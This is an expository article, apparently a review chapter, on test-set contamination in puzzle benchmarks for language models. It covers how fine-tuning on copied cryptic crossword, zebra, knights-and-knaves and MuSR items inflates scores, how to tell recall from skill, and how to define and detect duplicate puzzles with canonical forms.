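Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?*, encountered this when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the *Guardian* clues. They also tested it without fine-tuning, with only ten solved clues in the prompt.

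| Mistral 7B | Random split | Split by first two letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all training clues | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned and tested with one clue per answer | 8.0% | 1.7% |

The model without fine-tuning did about equally well on both test sets, so the disjoint test was no harder. Yet the model scored lower after fine-tuning on nearly 76,000 clues from the disjoint split than it did with ten examples. Losing the chance to recall answers can't explain this, since the model without fine-tuning had no training clues to recall. Most likely, fine-tuning taught the model to prefer the kinds of answer it saw in training. On this split, no correct test answer starts with the same two letters as any training answer, so a model that learned this preference would avoid the correct answers.

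The last row of the table supports this. With only one clue kept per answer, training and test share no answers on either split, and the two training sets are similar in size (47,844 and 42,793 clues). The score still fell from 8.0% to 1.7% when Sadallah and colleagues also separated answers by their first letters. Part of that fall corrects an inflated score, because related word forms in training can no longer help. But the fine-tuned model scored about three points below the prompted one, and the split itself seems to have caused that part of the fall.

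Rozner and colleagues tested whether T5 could produce unfamiliar words by training it to repeat its input, which it did perfectly on a disjoint split. This rules out a complete inability to write new answers, but T5 may still be less likely to guess them when they aren't in its input. They suggest that their preparatory training made T5 more likely to produce words outside the cryptic training set, which may partly explain why it worked. But that training also paired such words with ordinary definitions, so the improved score on the disjoint split no longer measures performance on completely unfamiliar answers.

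Researchers in other fields have found ways to separate these effects. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which studies programs that recognise malware from images of its code, adds a control to the retraining comparison. One model trains on a deduplicated set, and another trains on a random set of the same size that may contain copies of test items. Because the training sets are the same size, size can't explain a gap between the models' scores on the same deduplicated test. However, the random set also contains more repeats of its own items, so it is less varied.

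*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) combines the two comparisons. It retrains models on the released data, on deduplicated data and on data with random items removed, then scores each model separately on duplicated and other test samples. The same approach would work for puzzles. Suppose that removing copies from the training set lowers a model's score from 80% to 60% on the test puzzles that had copies there and from 55% to 50% on the others. The others had no copies to remove, so their five-point fall must have a different cause. If the smaller training set lowers both groups' scores equally, the copies added about 15 points on the puzzles they matched.

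Retraining also adds noise. In the captioning study, the score from a single training run could change by several points on one test set between one pass through the data and the next. When Rozner and colleagues repeated the original *Cryptonite* experiment with the same model and disjoint split, they got 10.9%, while Efrat and colleagues had got 7.64%. A difference of that size could easily hide the effect of a small overlap, so a retraining comparison needs several runs with the overlap and several without it.

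### Models that have already read the web

A large language model's pretraining data already contains most of the answer words, and perhaps the clues as well, however researchers split their own data. Without fine-tuning, the random and disjoint test sets are just two samples of clues. Mistral's scores of 4.4% and 4.6% on the two sets fit this, as do ChatGPT's scores of 8.9% on the random set and 9.5% on the disjoint one, although Sadallah and colleagues worded the two ChatGPT prompts slightly differently.

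Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, make the same point about their own tests, which involved no training. GPT-4 Turbo solved 23.5% of a sample from *Cryptonite* and 18.7% of a sample from the *Guardian* split by first two letters. To look for recall from pretraining, they collected clues published after the models' training cutoffs:

| Model | Older *Guardian* clues | New *Guardian* clues | New Lovatts clues |
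|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.4% | 5.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8% | 12.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.7% | 18.5% | 61.6% |

None of the three models did much worse on the new *Guardian* clues, so recalling old ones probably contributed little to their scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 43 points higher on clues from the puzzle publisher Lovatts (last column) than on the new *Guardian* clues, though both sets were new to it. Comparing old *Guardian* clues with new Lovatts clues would therefore have made newer puzzles look easier, which is why the comparison had to stay within one newspaper.

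Comparing old puzzles with new ones is a subset comparison that uses the date as a proxy for what the model trained on, and it has the same weakness as other subset comparisons. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell from their recent puzzles whether a difference in scores comes from exposure during training or from a change in difficulty over time. The set on which they compared all nine models includes only 56 of those recent puzzles, so chance alone could also move a score by several points.

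For cryptic crosswords, overlap can now do little to raise the best systems' scores. Chatterjee ran Darmok, which combines several language models, on 132 daily *Times* puzzles from May to October 2026, all published after the models' training cutoffs. It solved 3,844 of 3,876 clues, or 99.2%. These were full grids, where letters from crossing answers help, so this score isn't directly comparable with scores on isolated clues. But when a system already solves 99% of new clues, recall could add less than a point, even if every clue in a test were a copy.

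Darmok can also look up answers from past puzzles. To measure how much this helps, Chatterjee switched the lookup off and reran the system on 16 puzzles with 463 clues. It solved one fewer clue, which is within the normal variation between runs. The language models may still remember old answers from pretraining, but they evidently don't need a list of them. In 2021, by contrast, T5-Large scored 56% with access to familiar answers and 8% without it.

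### Overlap without a higher score

Some tests show no benefit from overlap. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on medical questions that require linking a chain of facts, for example from a symptom to a disease and then to a drug. The training questions used chains of one to three facts, and the 3,675 test questions used chains of two to five. Kansal and Jha grouped the test questions by the longest run of linked facts that also appeared in a training question. The model correctly answered 82.0% of the questions that shared no facts with a training question and 78.4% of those that shared a run of three, the longest possible.

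Kansal and Jha take the lower score as further evidence that the model reasons instead of memorising. But only 1.0% of the test questions, about 37, had the full overlap, and the model answered about 29 of them correctly (78.4%). Two more correct answers would have put the overlapping questions ahead. These questions were probably also harder, because a shared run of three facts requires a chain of at least three, while questions without overlap could have chains of as few as two. The lack of any clear trend across the intermediate levels of overlap is better evidence, since it rests on many more questions. Even so, the training and test questions shared background facts, so the overlap was closer to practice than to copying.

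*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* tested a small neural network on 180 Sudoku puzzles of size 6×6. The network was trained only on such puzzles and is not a language model. None of the test solutions appeared exactly in training, but every one was equivalent to a training solution after relabelling digits or rearranging rows and columns. The network still solved only 49.4% of the puzzles. If equivalent solutions count as copies, the overlap is 100%, so removing the copies would leave no test puzzles and A_clean would be undefined.

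A related network solved 96.5% of a set of 9×9 puzzles that had no overlap with its training data, even after every permitted rearrangement. It had trained on versions of its puzzles with the digits relabelled, and when trained without them it solved less than 1%. An equivalent solution in the training data can raise a score by recall only if the model recognises it in its new form. The 6×6 network had trained without relabelled versions, which may be why it gained so little from solutions that matched only after relabelling.

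## What a model learns from training on test puzzles

A model that trains on a test puzzle can learn its answer and also get better at other puzzles of the same kind. Removing copied puzzles from a test corrects only for the first effect, so how much readers can trust a cleaned score depends on the size of each effect.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured both effects by training Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model on copies of half of a benchmark and then testing it on both halves. Since Olmo 3 7B Instruct is not a reasoning model, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a worked solution to each training item, and trained Olmo on the items and solutions together.

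The experiment used three benchmarks: ZebraLogic, MuSR and MBPP. MuSR is a set of long reasoning stories, including murder mysteries in which the solver must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program lays out the facts of each case and a language model writes a story around them, so the same facts can produce many different stories. MBPP consists of short Python programming tasks.

| Benchmark (score before fine-tuning) | Training material | Copied half | Other half |
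|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| | Copies with reworded text | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| | Copies with clues shuffled and text reworded | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| | Copies with clues shuffled and categories replaced | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| | Copies with all three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% |
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| | New stories from the same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% |
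| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| | Reworked copies | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Training on exact copies of half the ZebraLogic test puzzles raised the score by 11.5 points on the copied half and 6.5 points on the other half. The 6.5 points measure the benefit of practice on the 500 training puzzles, and the other five are the extra benefit of having trained on the test puzzles themselves. The five-point estimate is rough, because chance alone can easily shift the difference between two sets of 500 puzzles by three points.

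The starting model makes this comparison even rougher, because it had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic that had leaked into Olmo 3's data. Many puzzles in the held-out half were therefore not new to it. Its starting score may partly reflect recall, and a model that had never seen the benchmark might show a wider gap between the trained and held-out halves.

Training on disguised copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, and training on copies with all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the training puzzles and Claude's solutions differed too much in style from the test. The rewriting may also have damaged some puzzles, since language models replaced the categories (colours became shapes, for example) and reworded the text, and one wrong word in a clue can leave a puzzle with no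 solution or with several.

On MuSR, both halves rose by about 20 points, whether the copies were exact or not. Training on a particular story made no measurable difference, so the model probably learned a method. After a shorter run on exact copies with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of these stories, Olmo solved 87.1%. With solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, Olmo solved 82.5%.

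By contrast, training on exact copies of half the MBPP tasks raised scores by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 points on the other, so most of the gain on the copied half was recall.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other benchmarks. After training on ZebraLogic, the models still scored 49% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions used as an imperfect comparison. After training on MuSR, they stayed at 28% to 30% on TrueDetective, a set of detective mysteries on which guessing gives about 24%. TrueDetective may be too hard for a small model to show a modest gain in skill. The gain from training on reworked MBPP tasks did carry over to HumanEval, a second set of programming tasks, where the score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

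In another control, they trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data that an automatic measure ranked closest in meaning to the test items, leaving out duplicates. The MuSR score barely changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. Loosely related text is evidently not enough to produce the gains. But this does not show that copies are necessary, because the data contained nothing much like a MuSR story, and most of the near matches for ZebraLogic were far easier zebra puzzles. Newly generated puzzles of the same size and style, with worked solutions by Claude, would have made a fairer comparison.

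### A few copies among ordinary training data

The models in those experiments were trained only on copies. Spiesberger and colleagues then mixed copies into ordinary data, replacing 500 of 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data with four copies each of 125 MuSR stories. They trained three models on this mixture, including Qwen3.5 9B, the newest model in any of the fine-tuning studies in this section. The scores after ten passes through the data were as follows.

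| Model | Stories tested | No copies | Reworked copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Copied | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Other | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Copied | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Other | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Copied | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Other | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Reworked copies raised the score on the *other* stories by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The evidence is stronger for the two Qwen models than for Olmo. After five passes, Olmo's scores on the other stories were about the same with and without copies, and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained without copies fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

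When trained on exact copies of test stories, the Qwen models solved almost all of those stories and also improved on the other stories. Olmo improved only on the copied ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the rate of copying realistic because they estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. That rate is far too high for zebra puzzles, though it may be right for simple programming tasks, which people write again and again. At that rate, copies of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles would make up 40% of the training data. In the one documented leak, if each copied puzzle appeared once among the 171,950 prompts, the rate per puzzle was about 0.06 in 10,000, nearly 70 times lower. The gain of 10 to 11 points is good evidence that gains can spread to uncopied items, but because of this difference in rates, it is not an estimate of how much accidental copying adds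 to a puzzle score.

### Recall and skill in knights-and-knaves puzzles

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested for recall by altering puzzles that a model had trained on. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of a single size. Some models were trained only on the puzzles and their answers, and others were also trained on worked solutions.

Some of their alterations changed the logic. A program replaced one person's statement, or part of it, and made sure that the new puzzle had a different answer, as in the lookalike of Oliver and Jacob's puzzle. A model that repeats the memorised answer to such a puzzle will always be wrong. Other alterations changed only the language, for instance by giving the characters uncommon names or reordering their statements.

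To summarise the results, Xie and colleagues defined a memorisation score:

memorisation score = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves in their original form. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after they are altered. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and still solves 450 of those 900 when one statement changes. Then Acc is 0.9 and CR is 0.5, so the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, which means the model solves 45% of the training puzzles only in their original form.

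A score above zero does not prove memorisation, because models also make random mistakes. If a model with no memory of the puzzles solves each one with probability 0.8, altered or not, then Acc and CR are both 0.8 and the score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This background level reaches its maximum of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the model solves half the puzzles. A low score is also ambiguous, since a model that solves no puzzles scores zero.

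The fine-tuned models scored well above the background level on hard puzzles. They solved nearly all of their three-person and five-person training puzzles, and their memorisation score reached about 0.5 on eight-person puzzles. Changing a puzzle's logic produced higher memorisation scores than most changes to its language, which fits the idea that the models had stored answers.

The exception was a version in which knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. The models solved almost none of these puzzles, and Llama's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful whatever the puzzle said. If so, the 0.8 mostly reflects this habit, which Llama could have picked up from any text, and is weak evidence that it memorised particular training puzzles.

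The same training also improved the models' accuracy on puzzles they had not seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers alone, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of the eight-person test puzzles, up from almost none. There are so many possible puzzles of that size that chance repeats can't explain the gain. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes.

Recall and skill can grow together. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of the training puzzles but fails 80% of those after they are changed. Its memorisation score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Later it solves all the training puzzles and fails 50% after the change, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The score has risen even though the model has become more consistent, because it now solves many more puzzles in their original form. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern during fine-tuning.

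They also trained models on wrong answers, to check whether the models had improved only by memorizing correct ones. In every training answer, they switched at least one person from knight to knave or the reverse. Llama still improved on unseen puzzles, and they suggest that it learned from the people who were still labelled correctly. That explanation is doubtful, because if each number of switches from one to five was equally likely, a five-person answer had three wrong labels on average, and only two correct ones. When every training answer was wrong, GPT-4o-mini did not improve on five-person puzzles and got worse on easier ones, but it did improve when no more than half of the answers were wrong. The test on unseen puzzles is stronger evidence than this experiment that the models gained skill.

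### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

The training method also affects how much a model memorises. In *Logic-RL*, a different team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people. The model was rewarded for correct answers in the required format. Its average accuracy on test puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, a size it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

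For comparison with reinforcement learning, *Logic-RL* fine-tuned the same starting model on its own correct answers, keeping the shortest for each puzzle. It changed a statement in the training puzzles, or reordered the statements, to track the memorisation score during both kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning raised test accuracy only slightly, while the memorisation score climbed quickly. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy much more, and the memorisation score hardly rose and sometimes fell.

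The *Logic-RL* team sums this up as "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the fine-tuning used the shortest correct answers, which contain little reasoning to learn from, whereas the reinforcement-trained model came to write answers about four times as long as before. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions might have done better, as it often did in the 2024 study. If the result holds more widely, a leak into reinforcement-learning data, like the one in Olmo 3, should lead to less recall than the same leak into fine-tuning data. This is a guess, because the team did not train on copies of a test set.

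The failure rates in both studies are now out of date. In 2024, the best models apart from OpenAI's o1 solved at most 11% of eight-person puzzles without special training. *Logic-RL* already reports 83% for o3-mini in early 2025. The distinction between solving a puzzle and solving it only in one form does not depend on the model. The results for Qwen3.5 show that a 2026 model can still recall every copied item after ten passes.

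### Altered puzzles as a test of closed models

Outsiders can't tell which puzzles in a closed model's training data were copied from a test, so many researchers alter well-known puzzles and check whether the model's score falls. If it does, they often conclude that the model had memorised the originals, which is a safe conclusion only if the altered puzzles are no harder.

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, dealt with this problem by keeping the logic fixed. Their benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, starts from two famous zebra puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", whose solutions appear on many websites. Both have five houses and five categories. For each puzzle they made 19 variants whose clues keep the same logical form. One variant only standardises the phrasing. Others replace the items with others of the same type, such as azure for yellow, or replace between one and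 all five of the categories, for example changing drinks to hobbies.

The score is the share of cells that a model filled in correctly, and guessing gives 20%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original "Einstein" puzzle. They did about as well as guessing when all five categories were replaced, or when the old categories were kept but given new items. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, kept a high score with up to two categories replaced, but its score fell when more were replaced.

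The deductions are the same in every variant, so harder logic can't explain this fall. The errors are even more direct evidence of recall. In puzzles with only some categories replaced, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. Working from the clues wouldn't make a model more accurate on rows that match the famous solution.

Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles in 42 sizes. On new five-by-five puzzles, six open models filled in between 14% and 34% of the cells correctly, and they did about as well on the disguised famous puzzles. Renaming therefore probably lowered their scores very little, though Beyer and Reed did not test this directly by renaming the new puzzles. The evidence for recall is strong, but it comes from two of the most widely copied logic puzzles and cannot be used to estimate how much recall adds to a score on 1,000 generated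 puzzles.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided the problem of difficulty by making puzzles easier. They changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and showing this takes a proof. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

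All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. The drop ranged from 13.4 points for OpenAI's o3 (from 87.6% to 74.2%) to 61.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 79.4% to 17.5%). Human annotators read the solutions from eight of the models and found material from the original puzzles. In about a fifth of its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost exactly the solution to the original, which was wrong for the unpuzzle.

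Scores might still fall on easier problems for reasons other than memory. For instance, a model may answer as if there were a trick and miss the plain answer. Malek and colleagues therefore rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. If the errors come from wording that recalls the famous puzzle, models should do better on the rewritten versions.

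| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested on this subset did better in the new setting. For GPT-4o, the familiar wording accounts for 19 points of the 25-point drop from the original to the unpuzzle. For o1, it accounts for only 9 of 27 points, so most of the drop has another cause. In this subset, o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals, and its five-point gain from the new setting amounts to about three problems.

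These results show that the models had stored the famous puzzles and that the stored solutions sometimes interfered with solving the altered versions. They are weaker evidence that the models needed memory to solve the originals, because a person who can prove the chameleon result may also misread the altered numbers and give the original proof out of habit.

### When the altered puzzle is harder

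*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the three studies and the hardest to interpret. It tested 21 models from 2025, including GPT-5, on ten kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and zebra puzzles. The models were given 1,389 puzzles in standard form and 5,250 altered ones, some of them unsolvable. Every model scored lower on the altered set. The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on "memorized stereotypes".

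But most of the alterations make the puzzles harder, and some are designed to. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of alteration lowered the open models' accuracy, and the effects varied widely.

| Puzzle | Alteration | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Letters in place of the numbers | −0.1 |
| Hitori | A code of letters that shifts from row to row | −4.4 |
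| Sudoku | Irregular regions or letters | −23.1 |
| Minesweeper | Numbers count clusters of mines instead of single mines | −29.6 |
| Zebra puzzles | Looser clues that each rule out less | −33.6 |
| Hitori | Larger grid | −43.5 |
| Binario | More empty cells and larger grid | −74.1 |

In Binario, the player fills a grid with zeros and ones. The altered versions leave many more cells empty, which raises the average number of ways to fill them from about 100 to 5 × 10^14. Even a model with no memory of any Binario puzzle would do worse on these. The looser zebra clues also make a solver program branch and backtrack more often. Harder puzzles need longer reasoning, and Liang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if an open model's reasoning ran past 32,768 tokens.

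The first row of this table is the best test of memory, because replacing numbers with letters leaves every Minesweeper deduction intact. The score hardly changed, but it should have fallen if the models had relied on stored Minesweeper grids or even on the puzzle's usual appearance. The Sudoku score doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because that variant combines letters with irregular regions, which change the constraints on each cell.

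Liang and colleagues give more weight to the Minesweeper puzzles that count clusters. The models did much worse on these than on the standard puzzles, even though a solver program needs fewer decisions to solve them. The researchers point out, however, that a model also has to keep track of which mines touch each other, and a count of the solver's decisions doesn't include this extra work at every step.

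Even if the models rely on stereotypes, that would not be contamination. A model can learn to assume that Sudoku regions are square, for example, by practicing on ordinary Sudoku, without seeing a test puzzle.

To separate memory from difficulty, researchers can apply the same alteration to new puzzles that no model has trained on. Let P and P′ be a model's scores on published puzzles before and after the alteration, and N and N′ its scores on new puzzles of the same kind before and after. The part of the fall that comes from recall is then about

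(P − P′) − (N − N′)

Suppose altering the puzzles lowers the model's score from 90% to 70% on the published puzzles and from 80% to 65% on the new ones. The 15-point drop on the new puzzles is due to the alteration alone, so only 5 of the 20 points lost on the published puzzles come from recall. In the 2024 knights-and-knaves study, which made a similar comparison, the fine-tuned models were generally less consistent when puzzles they had trained on were altered than when test puzzles were altered in the same ways. This is good evidence of memorisation because greater difficulty would have affected both.

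### What removing copies can correct

When gains spread from copied puzzles to uncopied ones, removing the copies from the test set corrects only part of the effect. Let b be the score that a model would have had without the copies in its training data, s the gain on all the test puzzles, and r the extra gain on the copied ones. With an overlap of c, the scores are

A_full = b + s + c·r

A_clean = b + s

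Removing the copied puzzles from the test takes c·r off the score but leaves s. In the MuSR experiment, Qwen3.5 trained on exact copies of half the test stories scored 100.0% on that half and 75.0% on the other, or 87.5% overall. Removing the copied stories lowers the score by 12.5 points, to 75.0%. But the model trained without copies scored 63.3% on the other half, so a gain of 11.7 points remains.

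Reworked copies raised the score on the remaining stories by 11.4 points, so removing the copied stories leaves almost the entire gain in place. The overall score falls only from 76.2% to 74.7%. An auditor who had found every reworked copy might conclude from this 1.5-point fall that the copies hardly mattered.

Whether the remaining gain is a problem depends on what researchers claim. The 74.7% score is a fair measure of how well the model solves new stories of the same kind. It is misleading as a comparison with a model that had no such practice, or as evidence of better general reasoning. Researchers could make the comparison fair by giving both models the same practice before the test. For a claim about general reasoning, they need a related test on which the model scores well above chance, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend.

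The size of s also varies too much between tests to allow a standard correction. It was about 20 points for MuSR when the training material consisted entirely of the copies, 6.5 for exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles and 2.4 for exact copies of MBPP tasks.

Removing the copies from the *training* data and retraining the model eliminates both r and s. Retraining is expensive, and if the developers replace the copies with other puzzles from the same generator, much of s may return as the effect of ordinary practice. Still, only retraining Olmo 3 without the ZebraLogic puzzles in its data would show their whole effect.

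## When two puzzles count as the same puzzle

Researchers need a rule for what counts as a copy before they can remove copied puzzles. A strict rule misses disguised copies, but a loose one can count every test puzzle as a copy, leaving nothing to test with. For example, a set of two-person knights-and-knaves puzzles can have no overlap under one reasonable definition and about 97% overlap under another.

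### Five definitions, from strict to loose

| Two puzzles are the same if they have | What this finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | Verbatim copies | Misses a copy with one changed name |
| The same text apart from names and order | Copies with new names or shuffled clues | Misses a Sudoku with two rows exchanged |
| The same clues after any change that the rules allow | Grids disguised by moving rows, columns or boxes | Misses a clue restated in another logical form |
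| The same solution | Puzzles made from one grid by blanking different cells | Matches unrelated puzzles when few solutions are possible |
| The same logical content, clue by clue | Restated clues and copies with a new story | Requires a translation of every clue into logic |

Comparing the text of puzzles is a crude way to find duplicates, but it still finds many. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) used LogicPuzzles, a 2015 collection of small logic-grid puzzles with 50 for training and 74 for testing. In the official release, 26 of the training puzzles were also in the test set, making up 35% of it. Removing them left 48 test puzzles.

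The second definition is stricter than it may look. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) generated letter-sum puzzles, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the addition must be correct. They removed duplicates that differed only in their letters, kept the 22,672 puzzles with a single solution, and split these at random into 500 for testing and 22,172 for training. But swapping the two numbers being added, or two of their letters in the same column, also leaves the problem essentially the same. For example, AB + CA always equals AA + CB. A check for renamed letters keeps both versions. If a test puzzle has one other such version among the 22,672, there is a 98% chance that this version is in the training set.

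Comparing solutions makes sense only for some puzzle types. An eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle has only 2^8 = 256 possible answers, so by the collision formula, 1,000 training puzzles would include the answers to about 98% of test puzzles. Most of those matches would be between puzzles with nothing else in common. But in 9×9 Sudoku, a shared solution almost always means one puzzle came from the other.

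The logical content of two puzzles has to be compared clue by clue. If a puzzle has only one solution, its clues taken together are logically equivalent to that solution, so comparing the full sets of clues would only compare the solutions again.

Some resemblances fall outside all five definitions. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) looked for puzzles with clues in the same cells, whatever the digits. In Extreme Sudoku, a set of 300 puzzles, 81% shared their layout with at least one other puzzle, and one layout appeared in 36 puzzles across all five difficulty levels. This suggests that the makers reused templates. The puzzles are not copies, because different digits in the same cells require different deductions.

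The definition also determines how many different puzzles a test contains. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) built a test of 500 Sudoku puzzles by rearranging and relabelling eight. The 500 puzzles all differ as text, but they count as only eight if puzzles related by Sudoku's symmetries are treated as the same. A model that treated equivalent puzzles alike would solve or fail them in groups of about 60, so its score would be far less precise than a score from 500 non-equivalent puzzles.

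### A standard form for knights-and-knaves puzzles

Checking every pair of puzzles under every possible renaming is slow. It is quicker to compute a canonical form for each puzzle, one standard version that all its equivalents share, and compare those. Xie and colleagues store their puzzles in a code that is a convenient starting point. It numbers the people from 0 and builds each statement from simple claims ("person 1 is telling the truth", "person 0 is lying") joined by "not", "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if". The rest takes five steps:

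1. Replace each name with a number.
2. Sort the parts whose order doesn't matter. The two sides of "and", "or" and "if and only if" can trade places, but those of "if … then" cannot.
3. Write out the statements in order of speaker, and repeat this for every way of numbering the people.
4. Keep the version that comes first alphabetically.
5. Turn it into a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer can look up quickly, and search for each test fingerprint among the training fingerprints.

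One puzzle in the dataset has two people, Zoey and Oliver. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Writing T1 for "person 1 is telling the truth" and L0 for "person 0 is lying", the two possible numberings give:

| Numbering | Statements after sorting |
|---|---|
| Zoey is 0, Oliver is 1 | not(T1); iff(L0, T1) |
| Oliver is 0, Zoey is 1 | iff(L1, T0); not(T0) |

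The second version comes first alphabetically, so it is the canonical form. Suppose another puzzle introduces Mia and then Jack. Mia says that Jack is a knave if and only if she is a knight, and Jack says that Mia is not a knight. The names, the order of the speakers and the order within Mia's statement have all changed, but the five steps produce the same string.

The number of ways to number the people grows from two for two people to 8! = 40,320 for eight. With eight people per puzzle, 1,000 training and 100 test puzzles produce about 44 million strings, which an ordinary computer can handle. More complex statements need an extra step, because "A and (B and C)" should match "(A and B) and C". *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) solves the same problem for arithmetic by flattening nested sums and products into sorted lists, so that a − (b − c) matches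 a − b + c.

The first 17 puzzles in one of the dataset's two-person files all have different texts, but four pairs share a canonical form. In the first puzzle of one pair, Sebastian says "Sebastian is a knight or Grace is a knight" and Grace calls Sebastian a knave. In the second, Aria says "Benjamin is a knight or Aria is a knight" and Benjamin calls Aria a knave.

Comparing canonical forms misses a fifth pair. Zoey says "If Jacob is a knight then Zoey is a knight" in one puzzle, and Harper says "Harper is a knight or Emma is a knave" in the other. Both claims are false only when the speaker is a knave and the other person is a knight, so they have the same meaning, and the second speakers' statements also match. To find such pairs, a program can replace each statement with its truth table, which lists whether the statement is true for each combination of knights and knaves. This takes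 little computation, since a statement in an eight-person puzzle needs only 256 entries. When compared by meaning, the 17 puzzles include only 12 different ones.

A truth table also reveals a symmetry that few people would think of as copying. In Oliver and Jacob's puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that the two are of the same kind. Suppose Oliver's "and" becomes "or", and Jacob says that the two are of different kinds. The answer reverses, so that only Jacob is a knight, and every step of the reasoning has a counterpart with knights and knaves exchanged. These count as the same puzzle under a definition that allows every mathematical symmetry, but not under one that allows only changes of names and order. The narrower definition seems better for detecting recall, because the words and the answer have both changed.

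### What changes for zebra puzzles

In a zebra puzzle, the names of people, drinks and hobbies are arbitrary, and so is the order of the categories. But the order of the houses matters, because a clue such as "there is one house between Alice and Bob" can become false if two houses swap places. Reversing the whole street is the only rearrangement that preserves every distance between houses, and it also swaps left and right.

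Trying every renaming would be hopeless for large puzzles, since a 6×6 puzzle has about 1.4 × 10^17 of them. But each puzzle has a single solution, and that allows a shortcut: name every item after the house it belongs to. In the puzzle with Peter, Arnold and Eric, Peter, tea and gardening belong to house 1, so they become person 1, drink 1 and hobby 1. The six clues are then:

- Person 2 is not in house 1.
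- Person 3 has drink 3.
- Hobby 3 is not in house 1.
- Hobby 2 is directly to the left of drink 3.
- Person 2 has drink 2.
- Drink 3 is not in house 2.

A program can sort these clues, repeat the process for all six orders of the three categories, and keep the version that comes first. If it also treats a reversed street as the same puzzle, it must compare 12 versions. A 6×6 puzzle has 720 versions, or 1,440 with reversals.

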